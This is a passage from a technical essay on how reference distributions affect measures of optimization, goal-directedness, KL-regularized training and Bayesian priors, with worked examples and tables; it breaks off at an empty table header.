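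The other part of the limit means that more divergence stops helping once K exceeds roughly log(pM). Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the preference labels had no noise. If gains are proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises them by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to log M itself fitted almost as well.

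The same pattern held for best-of-n and for exponential tilting, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' warning, because both procedures selected from the same 8,192 sampled replies per prompt using only the proxy reward. Neither could drift in ways unrelated to that reward, as a policy in RL training can.

### Whether the default is the whole problem

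The initial model is a convenient default because anyone can sample from it. Most optimizers have nothing comparable to sample from. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called the default "the entire problem" and gave the example of getting a taco. We have to know that this is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert before we can choose a sensible default.

The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, yet Yudkowsky's measure gives the first vastly more bits if the default is spread over all possible states of the world. If the default is instead a random press of one of the two buttons, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. Much of the paradox therefore comes from using a default that leaves out the buttons.

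Another commenter worried that optimization would disappear as our knowledge grew, since someone who fully understood the robot would not be surprised by a tidy room. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's setup avoids this because the default describes what would happen without the robot. The robot's score rises as we become more certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy.

The reply to the commenters was that a controlled experiment can supply the default. The experimenter sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets up the same room again and records what happens without it. For a robot in a room, this answers the objection that the default exists only in the observer's mind.

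High scores require many trials, though. If 100 rooms without a robot all stay untidy, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a tidy room is below about 3%, which supports a score of about 5 bits. Supporting 11 bits in the same way takes about 6,100 rooms. We also can't determine by experiment which control to use. We have to decide whether the housemate is at home in the rooms without a robot, much as we have to choose an inaction baseline for an impact measure.

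The default also has to leave out the optimizer and nothing else. Suppose a friend drives us to the airport through an unfamiliar city. We can't predict the turns, but we expect to arrive on time because we believe the driver is competent. If we sample from our actual beliefs, we therefore arrive on time whichever turns we imagine. To get a default in which the car turns at random, we have to remove the driver's competence from our beliefs while keeping the streets and the traffic. One critic concluded that this requires identifying the agent first, so we can use the measure to check a claim that something is an agent, but not to find agents.

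Alex Altair, who has also worked on measures of optimization, looked for a property that does not depend on an observer's beliefs and, in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, proposed the Kolmogorov complexity of the system's state. An ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, and Altair suggests that a system is objectively being optimized when the complexity of its state is falling. The mathematics was still unfinished.

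The result again depends on the choice of universal machine. The choice hardly matters for an ice cube, because the difference in complexity between ice and water is enormous compared with the few thousand bits needed to translate between machines. But for the robot's room, a change of programming language could reverse the gain of only 11 bits. The proposal also counts a pond freezing overnight as optimization, because the pond becomes simpler, even though nobody is aiming at anything. It doesn't count an author filling a blank notebook with a novel, because the contents become more complex.

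### Measures of goal-directedness

The measures so far judge an optimizer by its results. We can instead ask how well a goal explains its choices. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. For a single decision, their measure works as follows:

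1. Take a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
2. For each value of a parameter β, predict that the system chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · expected utility). (This β is a measure of competence, not the coefficient of a KL penalty.)
3. Use the β that predicts the system's actual choices best.
4. Subtract the score of a uniform guess, where both scores are average log probabilities.

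They derive these predictions from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility and so adds as few assumptions as possible. The result can also be written as

KL(π||uniform) − KL(π||prediction)

The score is therefore the part of the system's divergence from the uniform policy that the goal explains.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction of the mouse's move has an average log probability of −0.50 and a uniform guess has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

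These figures depend on the list of actions. If we add a third action, staying put, which neither mouse ever takes, a uniform guess has an average log probability of −1.10. The first mouse's score rises from 0.19 to 0.46 nats and the second's from 0.69 to 1.10, although their behavior has not changed.

The measure avoids Wentworth's problem with units, because multiplying the utilities by 10 only divides the best β by 10. It is also zero when the system cannot affect the goal. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, since the same utility function predicts both perfectly if β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign when the system does worse than random would distinguish the two mice.

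If we do not know the goal, we can search over many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts the system's behavior. We must also choose which variables the functions may depend on. If they may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would reveal little. If we leave out a variable that the system's goal depends on, the score can be misleadingly low.

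The two versions gave different results in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal region without going over a cliff. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region from one square to four and measured the best policy each time. Its score for the true goal fell because more policies now succeeded. When they searched over possible goals, the score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest squares and so seemed to be aiming for those in particular.

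*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead uses the optimal policy as the reference. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that is always finite, to measure how far a language model's moves in a grid are from optimal. In larger grids and grids with more obstacles, the agent's moves were further from optimal and more random. An agent that tries hard but plans badly looks less goal-directed by this measure, whereas its score against a uniform reference depends on how far its choices still favor the goal over chance.

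Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measure of agency can avoid such choices. They start from an existing definition on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. Deciding whether a system meets these conditions requires four commitments, which together make up a reference frame:

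- A boundary between the system and its surroundings. If a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or not.
- A set of causal variables. With some choices of variables, a causal analysis identifies an agent, and with others it does not.
- A principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones, since a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.
- A decision about which changes in behavior count as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts in one sense but not in another.

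Maximum entropy is one proposed principle for narrowing down the possible goals. It rules out some trivial answers but not others. For example, a utility function that assigns everything the same value fits any behavior, but it predicts only uniform choices and therefore scores zero.

Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. If its dial has ten settings and the room follows the dial, the goal "20°" predicts its behavior perfectly, so the thermostat gets the maximum score of 3.3 bits. It would score zero under a default in which a stuck dial stays where it is. To handle such cases, *Measuring Optimization Power* also requires that no simpler description make talk of goals unnecessary. For example, if a coin always lands heads, we can just say so without supposing that it wants to.

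Abel and colleagues argue philosophically in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. They call the commitments arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one choice is possible. Some conclusions may hold in every reasonable frame, just as a better outcome scores at least as many bits as a worse one under every default. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest developing Dennett's idea into a rule that favors frames with more predictive or explanatory power.

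## Testing how much a result depends on the reference

If a conclusion holds under every reference distribution that a reasonable person could defend, nobody has to settle which one is right. The following procedure checks for this and works for all the definitions covered so far:

1. Write down the reference precisely enough for someone else to recompute the result. This includes the list of possibilities, any weights and, for KL divergence, the order of the two distributions.
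2. List the rivals that a reasonable person could defend, before seeing what results they give.
3. Recompute the result under each rival. Change nothing else, except settings such as β that need separate tuning for each reference.
4. Report the range of results and which conclusions hold under all the references. A ranking may hold even if the numbers change.

Step 3 means rescoring the same behavior if the reference is only used to measure a finished model, and training again if the reference was part of training. Before retraining, we can work out which replies a new reference would favor by using the identity that converts a change of reference into a change of reward.

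### How far a result can move

When we replace a reference p with another reference p′, the divergence of a policy π changes by

KL(π||p′) − KL(π||p) = the average under π of log(p/p′)

The policy's own probabilities cancel, so we can estimate the change by sampling replies from the policy, computing each reply's log probability under both references and averaging the differences.

If p and p′ never differ by more than a factor of c, the divergence changes by at most log c, so a factor of 2 changes it by at most 1 bit. References that differ by a factor of 1.1 on each token can differ by 27.5 bits over 200 tokens, so for long texts this bound is too loose to be useful and the sampled average is more informative.

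Changing the reference often affects the gap between two models' divergences less than it affects either divergence. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one event. The gap changes by at most 2d · log c. If d is 0.1 and c is 2, a model that leads by more than 0.2 bits will still lead after the reference changes.

Similar bounds apply to the other definitions:

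- For a simplicity prior, the invariance theorem is the same bound, with the length of the longer translator in place of log c.
- For an average loss over auxiliary goals, if no goal's weight changes by more than a factor c, neither does the average.
- For relative reachability, a new baseline raises the penalty by at most the penalty for going from the new baseline to the old one. If the wind breaks one of three vases, the starting state and the inaction baseline are 0.5 apart, so the agent's penalty can differ by at most 0.5 between them.

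No finite c exists if one reference gives zero probability to something that the other allows. Sampling can miss this problem. If one in 10,000 of the model's replies has zero probability under p′, the model's divergence from p′ is infinite, but a sample of 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of containing no such reply.

### Why rare events are fragile

Suppose a default distribution covers 1,000 outcomes, and we replace 1% of it with a uniform distribution over the same outcomes. Each outcome loses 1% of its old probability and gains a probability of 1 in 100,000. The table shows how this changes the negative logarithm of a single outcome's probability.

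| Original probability | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 bits | 16.5 bits |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 0 | infinite | 16.6 bits |

Mixing 1% of any distribution into the default can raise a figure by at most 0.015 bits, because no probability falls by more than 1%. But it can lower a high figure by a lot. To report the 29.9 bits to within one bit, we would have to be sure that the default's uniform part has a weight below about one in a million, and hardly anyone knows a default distribution that well.

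### Robust Bayesian analysis

Statisticians have long faced the same problem with priors. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst works with a set of priors instead of one and reports the range of answers. Bose's *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors* explains that the answer is robust if this range is small.

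One common set is the contamination class, which Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, write as

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

Here π₀ is the analyst's best guess, q is any distribution from a chosen family, and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst considers possible. The example above used one particular q. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes this class and two others, one that limits ratios of probabilities and one that limits the change in any event's probability. The table shows how much an event's score, in bits, can change within each class.

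| Set of references | Event with probability 1/2 | Event with probability 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Every probability within a factor of 2 | 0.4 to 2.0 bits | 18.9 to 20.9 bits |
| 1% of any other distribution mixed in | 0.99 to 1.01 bits | 6.6 to 19.9 bits |
| No event's probability changes by more than 0.01 | 0.97 to 1.03 bits | 6.6 bits to infinity |

A result can look robust or fragile depending on the set, so the choice of set also needs to be justified. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) lists Berger's criteria for a good set: it should be easy to specify and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and usable in higher dimensions.

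The set of all priors usually gives a useless range, with posterior probabilities anywhere from 0 to 1. But when it does give a useful conclusion, few people can object to it. Pericchi's example is Berger and Sellke's 1987 proof that p-values do not measure evidence for or against a precise null hypothesis.

Testing a small set of references can give false reassurance. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) warns that an analyst who uses a family such as bell curves with various means and widths makes strong assumptions about the tails, usually without being able to justify them. A result that looks robust within such a family turns out to be extremely sensitive when the same analysis covers much larger sets. Likewise, someone who tests a KL result only on checkpoints of one model learns little about behaviors that all the checkpoints make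 rare.

Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, say this sensitivity arises because the analyst looks for the worst prior after seeing the data, and the data may be almost impossible under that prior. They regard this as an extreme case of dilation, in which a range gets wider after an observation. For a milder example, suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1% and we allow 1% contamination, so the range is 0.99% to 1.99%. After evidence that is 100 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, the range is 50% to 67%.

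According to *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008), Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predicted the data, remain sensitive to the prior even with unlimited data, while estimates of a quantity within one model may stop depending on it. An audit should therefore test sensitivity to the prior separately for claims that one hypothesis beats another and for claims about the size of an effect.

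### Combining several reference policies

Instead of reporting results under several references, a developer can train with all of them at once. As mentioned earlier, this is equivalent to using their rescaled geometric mean as a single reference. To prove it, we add up the KL penalties with weights w_i that sum to one:

Σ w_i · KL(π||p_i) = the average under π of [log π − Σ w_i · log p_i]

The last sum is the logarithm of the product of all the p_i^(w_i), which is the weighted geometric mean of the references. Let F be the total of this mean over all replies, and let G be the mean divided by F, so that G's probabilities sum to one. Then

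Σ w_i · KL(π||p_i) = KL(π||G) − log F

F doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. A reply is ruled out if any one reference gives it zero probability.

Suppose one reference answers half the time and otherwise asks a question, while another answers half the time and otherwise refuses. With equal weights, G always answers, because answering is the only behavior they share. F is 1/2, so even G has an average divergence of 1 bit from the two references.

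*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) also analyzes the opposite order, KL(p_i||π). With this order, the combined reference is the ordinary average, which in this example answers half the time, asks a quarter of the time and refuses a quarter of the time. The penalty is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a behavior that at least one reference has.

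The table compares ways of combining two equally weighted references when one gives a reply a probability of 10% and the other 1 in a million. The figures are before any rescaling.

| Combination | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 5% |
| Geometric mean | 0.03% |
| Harmonic mean | 2 in a million |
| Minimum | 1 in a million |

The harmonic mean comes from *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024). Le, Tran and colleagues could not solve the weighted sum exactly, so they maximized a lower bound on the objective. The cautious imitator described earlier uses the minimum.

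### Averaging and the worst case

A limit on the average divergence is weaker than the same limit on the largest divergence. With three equally weighted references, an average of 1 nat allows the policy to diverge by 3 nats from one reference if it matches the other two. If that reference produces an event once in a million replies, the policy can then produce it in up to 26% of replies. Limiting the largest divergence to 1 nat lowers that cap to 9.5%.

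If the references have the same support, the best policy under a penalty on the largest divergence still has a geometric mean of them as its reference, but the developer no longer chooses the weights. The weights are those that minimize the highest objective value a policy can achieve, so they depend on the reward and β.

Adding two near-copies of one model to the references triples that model's influence on an average but barely changes a worst-case penalty. However, a single absurd reference can dominate a worst-case penalty. For example, a uniform distribution over tokens would give all fluent text a large penalty. Averaging therefore makes more sense when the references are rough estimates of the same thing, and a worst-case penalty makes more sense when any one of them might be the only one that gives a dangerous output low probability.

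### Experiments with several references

The evidence that using several references improves training is mixed. Le and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with two or three references and compared them with models trained by ordinary DPO. On six preference datasets, accuracy at telling the preferred reply from the rejected one rose by up to about 7 percentage points. But they computed each method's accuracy from an implicit reward that depends on that method's references, so the scores could differ even if the trained models were identical. Their results on general benchmarks don't have this problem, and using three references raised the average score on those by 1.0 to 1.3 points.

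They also found that models from different families can differ by hundreds of units in the log probability of the same reply. This sometimes made the training loss infinite, so they clipped the additional references to stay near the one that training started from. On one small dataset, accuracy was 54% with ordinary DPO, 45% with two references and no clipping, and 61% with clipping.

Wu and Echarghaoui's *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite result with seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy by the model's own probabilities. For six of the seven references, ordinary DPO with that reference alone beat every combined method, with one exception on one of the two datasets. Methods that gave more weight to confident references did badly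 because the most confident one was often wrong. They suggest that a reference mainly keeps the text coherent, so one is enough.

Their experiment is too small to settle this. It used 5,000 training pairs and three to five random seeds. The references also performed about equally well, and they did not fully tune β. When Liu and colleagues tuned β for each reference, the choice of reference made a clear difference for one of their two models.

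*SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) averaged the parameters of two SFT models and used the result as the reference. Across three models and three benchmarks, a GPT-4 judge preferred models trained with this reference to models trained with an ordinary one in 51% to 57% of comparisons. The formulas above don't apply, because averaging parameters is not the same as averaging probabilities.

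Combining references helps more when each contributes something different. In *Learning When to Think*, Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that answers easy questions about images directly and reasons at length about hard ones. They used two models as references, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

| Reference | Share of replies with long reasoning | Score on MathVision |
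|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 1.9% | 30% |
| Reasoning model | 97.4% | 44% |
| Ordinary average of both | 24.1% | 61% |

A geometric mean would probably have worked badly, since each model assigns very low probability to text in the other's style. *DemoPSD* (2026), by contrast, uses a geometric mixture of a teacher and a student because it gives a token substantial probability only if both support it.

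Lin and colleagues also show how a reference can change by accident. They drew 70% of their training samples from the direct model but wanted a reference with equal shares, so they reweighted the samples. Without the reweighting, long reasoning fell to 0.13% of replies. According to the formula for the optimal policy, skipping the reweighting should raise the odds of a direct answer by a factor of only 2.3, so something else in training must have amplified the error.

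Good weights may also vary within a reply. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to imitate specialists in mathematics, code and following instructions by minimizing a weighted sum of KL divergences. With equal weights, the model closed 54% of the gap to the specialists. It closed 91.5% when the weights changed at each token to favor specialists whose predictions had moved unusually far from the model they all started from. The training used no separate reward, so these results don't show how the weights would interact with a flawed reward.

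### A worked audit

Suppose a company announces that its assistant, model A, is "almost twice as optimized" as a competitor's model B, because training moved A 0.82 bits from its starting model and B 0.44 bits from its own. Both companies most prefer that their assistant answer, then that it ask a question, and last that it refuse. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Answers | Asks a question | Refuses |
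|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Model B | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| A's starting model | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| B's starting model | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The claim measures each model against a different reference. It would also be reasonable to use either starting model as the reference for both, or a uniform distribution over the three kinds of reply. We recompute the divergences under each of these references and also compute Yudkowsky's score, using the same reference as its default distribution.

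| Reference | Divergence of A | Divergence of B | Yudkowsky score of A | Yudkowsky score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's starting model | 0.82 bits | 0.40 bits | 1.23 bits | 0.99 bits |
| B's starting model | 0.08 bits | 0.44 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Uniform | 1.04 bits | 0.50 bits | 1.47 bits | 1.17 bits |

We could have seen from the bound on gaps that a reversal was possible. The starting models differ by up to a factor of 3, and d is 0.3, so the gap could move by up to 0.95 bits, which is more than A's lead of 0.42 bits. B has the larger divergence whenever the reference answers more than about 3.5 times as often as it asks. The result in the uniform row therefore depends on how the list divides answers. If it divided them into ten kinds that both models used equally often, a uniform reference would answer ten times as often as it asked, and B would have the larger divergence.

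The ranking by Yudkowsky's score is secure. A answers more often than B, and both avoid refusing equally often, so A scores higher under any default that gives all three kinds of reply some probability. An honest report would say:

Model A gives the preferred kind of reply more often than model B (90% against 60%) and scores 0.05 to 0.30 bits higher under the three defaults we tested. But we cannot say whether training changed A or B more, because each model is further than the other from its own starting model.

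## Arguments for one reference distribution over the others

If an audit shows that a result depends on the reference distribution, anyone who wants to use the result has to argue for one reference. They can argue from symmetry that the distribution should treat certain possibilities alike because we know nothing that distinguishes them. They can also argue from purpose, based on what the number is for, such as finding out how much difference a robot made, and on facts that bear on that use.

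### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference holds that if we have no reason to favor any of n possibilities, each should get probability 1/n. As the square example showed, the answer can depend on whether we apply it to sides or areas. The best-known case is a paradox that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in the late 1880s. Draw a chord, a straight line across a circle, at random. What is the chance that it is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle? A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint is within half a radius of the center. Bertrand gave three answers:

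- 1/2, if the chord's distance from the center is uniform.
- 1/3, if the chord's ends are uniform on the circumference. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the third of the circle between the opposite corners.
- 1/4, if the chord's midpoint is uniform over the circle's area, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area.

*The Principles of Probability* (2025) argues that we should not have expected a unique answer. In this problem, indifference requires only that rotating the circle leave the distribution unchanged, and the paper proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with that requirement. For example, always drawing a diameter, in a random direction, gives an answer of 1.

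In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, Shackel identifies exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. The first is to distinguish several problems hidden in Bertrand's question, and the second is to show that the question is well posed. The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried the second.

### Invariance

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, starts from the rule that if we have the same information in two problems, we should assign the same probabilities in both. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, applies this to Bertrand's question by imagining long straws thrown at a circle on the floor. The question does not give the circle's size or position, so if it has a definite answer, the answer cannot depend on them. The argument then goes as follows:

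1. Draw a smaller circle with the same center. Apart from scale, the straws should produce the same distribution of chords on both circles. This requires the chance that a midpoint lies within distance r of the center to be (r/R)^q, where R is the circle's radius and q is some positive number.
2. The chance of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. Bertrand's 1/2 corresponds to q = 1 and 1/4 to q = 2, but the distribution behind 1/3 does not have this form for any q.
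3. Now shift the circle slightly. The distribution stays the same only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague threw broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords closely matched the prediction. Jaynes acknowledged that a precise machine could produce any distribution, but someone who cannot reliably hit the circle also cannot consistently produce different distributions on two neighboring circles. The prediction therefore depends on the thrower's lack of skill as well as on symmetry.

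*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) objects that invariance gives a definite answer only after someone specifies how to select the chord, because the same symmetries can lead to any of Bertrand's answers. If we choose the chord's two ends by spinning a pointer at the circle's center, for example, the answer is 1/3 for a circle of any size in any position, because the pointer moves with the circle.

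Invariance requirements can also be too strong for any distribution to satisfy. Suppose a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and we want the chance that it is at least three-quarters wine. The chance is 1/2 if the fraction of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is. Jaynes could not solve this problem and suggested that it leaves so much unspecified that no distribution has all the required symmetries. Müller's search for a natural universal machine failed for a similar reason.

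### Maximum entropy

The principle of maximum entropy selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts, such as an average. If there are finitely many outcomes and no known facts, this is the uniform distribution. Jaynes justifies the principle partly by showing that, over many trials, the frequencies it selects are the ones that can arise in the greatest number of ways. This count weights every sequence of results equally, so it applies the principle of indifference to sequences.

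Entropy depends on the unit for continuous quantities, as we saw earlier. Jaynes derived a version that does not:

H = −∫ p(x) · log(p(x)/m(x)) dx

Here m is a measure that describes how densely the possibilities lie along x. If m is a probability distribution, H is −KL(p||m), so maximizing entropy means staying as close to m as the known facts allow. If the known fact is the average of some function f, the solution is

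p(x) = m(x) · exp(λ · f(x)) / Z

where λ makes the average come out right. This has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with m in place of the reference policy and λf in place of r/β. If we know nothing else, p is simply m. Maximum entropy therefore tells us how to adjust a reference distribution to new facts, but we need another argument for the one we start with. Jaynes hoped that invariance would supply it.

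The principle makes predictions that can fail. Around 1900, classical mechanics combined with maximum entropy gave the wrong heat capacities. Real systems had less entropy than predicted because energy comes in discrete levels, which classical mechanics did not account for. Similarly, weighting all functions equally fails to predict what neural networks learn, which shows that training favors some functions over others.

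### Jeffreys priors and reference priors

Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, proposed a rule that gives equivalent distributions however we express the unknown quantity. If the probability of data x depends on an unknown θ, the prior density is proportional to

√I(θ), where I(θ) = −E[∂² log p(x|θ)/∂θ²]

I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish θ from nearby values. If θ is the chance of failure in a trial, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1−θ)). The Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)), so it gives values near 0 and 1 more weight than a uniform prior does.

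Jeffreys's rule makes the prior depend on the experiment. If we measure a square's side with an error of fixed size, the prior is uniform in the side, but if we measure its area that way, the prior is uniform in area. *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010) points out that the prior even depends on how we decide when to stop the experiment. Suppose the only failure in 20 trials is the last one. The estimated chance of failure on the next trial is 7.1% if we had planned to run 20 trials, but 4.9% if we had planned to stop at the first failure.

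José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior under which we expect to learn the most from the data. Statisticians call this a "reference prior", a narrower term than "reference distribution". *The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) measures expected learning by the average of KL(posterior||prior), and compares priors as the number of repetitions of the experiment grows without limit. With one unknown parameter and some regularity conditions, this method gives the Jeffreys prior.

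When a model has several unknowns, the reference prior usually depends on which one we want to estimate. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, look for a single prior that works reasonably well for all of them, and say they know of no problem with several unknowns where they would recommend the Jeffreys prior. Their example has 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior acts like half an extra observation in every category, so the two observed categories get a combined probability of only 0.8%. A uniform prior adds a whole observation to each category and gives them even less. They recommend adding about 0.001 to each category, which gives the two observed categories 50% and 25%. Anyone estimating a reference policy from a few observations of many kinds of behavior would face the same problem.

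### The minimax argument

Coding theory offers another argument. Suppose we have to assign probabilities to a sequence of results before seeing it. Afterward, we compare our total loss with that of the value of θ that would have predicted the sequence best. The difference is the regret, and the minimax distribution q keeps it as small as possible in the worst case:

min_q max_x [log(1/q(x)) − log(1/p(x|θ̂))]

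θ̂ is the best value in hindsight. The table shows the regret over 100 trials, each of which can succeed or fail.

| Distribution | No failures | 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 6.7 bits | 3.0 bits |
| Jeffreys prior | 4.1 bits | 3.7 bits |
| Exact minimax | 3.7 bits | 3.7 bits |

The Jeffreys prior comes close to the minimax value except near the edges, where failures are very rare or very common. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (Takeuchi and Barron, 2024) describes how to correct this by giving the edges more weight.

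Bernardo's argument and the minimax argument both lead to the Jeffreys prior, but they are not independent support for it because they rest on closely related mathematical problems. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) recounts a theorem by Robert Gallager that connects them. If we measure the excess loss against the true value of θ instead of the best value in hindsight, its smallest possible worst-case average equals the most information that the data can carry about θ under any prior.

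The minimax answer also changes with the task. Jääsaari (2017), in *Minimax Optimal Bayes Mixtures for Memoryless Sources*, proves that when there are many categories and few observations, the best prior of this type adds a third of an observation to each category, not a half. Krichevskiy (1998), in *Laplace's law of succession and universal encoding*, finds that adding about 0.509 is better than adding a half if only the next result matters. The minimax argument thus depends partly on what the prior is for, because someone has to choose the loss and the set of rivals.

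### Estimating risk after no failures

Suppose a system completes n trials without a failure. With a uniform prior, the chance of failure on the next trial is

∫ θ(1−θ)^n dθ / ∫ (1−θ)^n dθ = 1/(n+2)

With the Jeffreys prior, the chance is 0.5/(n+1). Using the uniform prior is like adding one failure and one success to the data, and using the Jeffreys prior is like adding half of each.

| Trials without a failure | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Ratio |
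|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,002 | 1 in 20,002 | 2.00 |

When there are no real failures, more trials do not bring the two estimates closer in proportion, because the imaginary failures determine both. With 10 real failures in 1,000 trials, the real failures would outweigh the imaginary ones, and the estimates would be 1.10% and 1.05%.

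Other principles give different answers. The exact minimax distribution for 101 trials gives a 0.36% chance of failure on the last trial if the first 100 succeed. An invariance argument by Jaynes leads to a prior proportional to 1/(θ(1−θ)), which adds no imaginary results. After a run without failures, the posterior is improper, with essentially all its weight on θ = 0. Jaynes defends this with the example of a chemist who sees one sample of an unknown compound dissolve and concludes that every sample will. A uniform prior would give only a 2/3 chance that the next sample dissolves. But Jaynes accepts the uniform prior if we already know that both results are possible. In a safety test, we usually know that failure is possible, so the chemist's reasoning would be reckless.

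A factor of two in the estimated harmful share matters more for a quantilizer than for a KL limit. If 1,000 replies from a reference policy contain no harmful ones, the two priors put the harmful share at about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Using the lower figure halves the cap on a quantilizer's harmful share, but under a KL limit of 1 nat the cap falls only from 22% to 20%. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the advice that if the choice of noninformative prior strongly affects the answer, the analyst probably needs subjective information about the problem.

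### Grounds from purpose

A default distribution or baseline is justified when we want to know what difference an agent makes, because it serves as a control group without the agent. If we randomly assign rooms to have a robot or not, the two groups differ on average only in the robot and its effects. We still have to decide what the control rooms contain. Someone deciding whether to replace an old robot should compare the new one with the old one, rather than with a room that has no robot. If the old robot tidies on 90% of days, a new one that always succeeds scores only 0.15 bits against that baseline.

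When we want to limit harm, we can justify a reference policy by showing that the conduct it describes is already known to be acceptable. If people's usual conduct causes little harm, the quantilizer's guarantee limits expected harm to a known multiple of that amount. The guarantee also holds for a uniform policy, but it is no use there because nobody has shown that acting at random causes little harm. This argument does not establish that the conduct will remain acceptable in new situations, or that a model trained to imitate it is accurate enough. It also gives no reason to think that the best policy is close to the reference policy.

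**The distribution on which developers fitted the proxy reward** is a good reference when we want to trust the reward. If the reward model's average error on replies from this distribution is e, its average error under a policy that makes no reply more than k times as likely is at most k · e. But the replies themselves may not be acceptable, since developers may have deliberately included many offensive ones so that the reward model would learn to score them low. A developer who wants both safe conduct and an accurate reward may therefore need two reference policies, with a limit on the divergence from each.

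**An agreed convention** justifies using one reference when we want comparable numbers, but, as with an agreed universal machine, it gives no reason to believe predictions based on those numbers. In the audit of models A and B, the companies could have agreed to measure both models from either starting model, and their choice would have determined which had moved further.

### Applying the principles to the four definitions

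Maximum entropy is not in the table below because it needs a reference distribution to start from. Two of the minimax entries need explanation.

Suppose we want the reference for a KL penalty to predict a list of trusted policies as well as possible in the worst case. The distribution that minimizes the largest KL(trusted||reference) is a weighted arithmetic average of the policies. But this kind of average was the least cautious of the combinations compared earlier, because it allows any behavior that one of the policies allows. The minimax argument therefore supports the average as a protection against bad predictions, but doesn't show that it protects against harm.

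For a simplicity prior, the rivals are all computable predictors. Every sequence of n bits has some computable predictor that gets it entirely right, so minimizing the worst-case regret means giving every sequence the same probability, 2^(−n). The minimax predictor therefore treats every bit as a fair coin toss and never learns from earlier bits.

| Definition | Indifference and invariance | Jeffreys and reference priors | Minimax argument | Grounds from purpose |
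|---|---|---|---|---|
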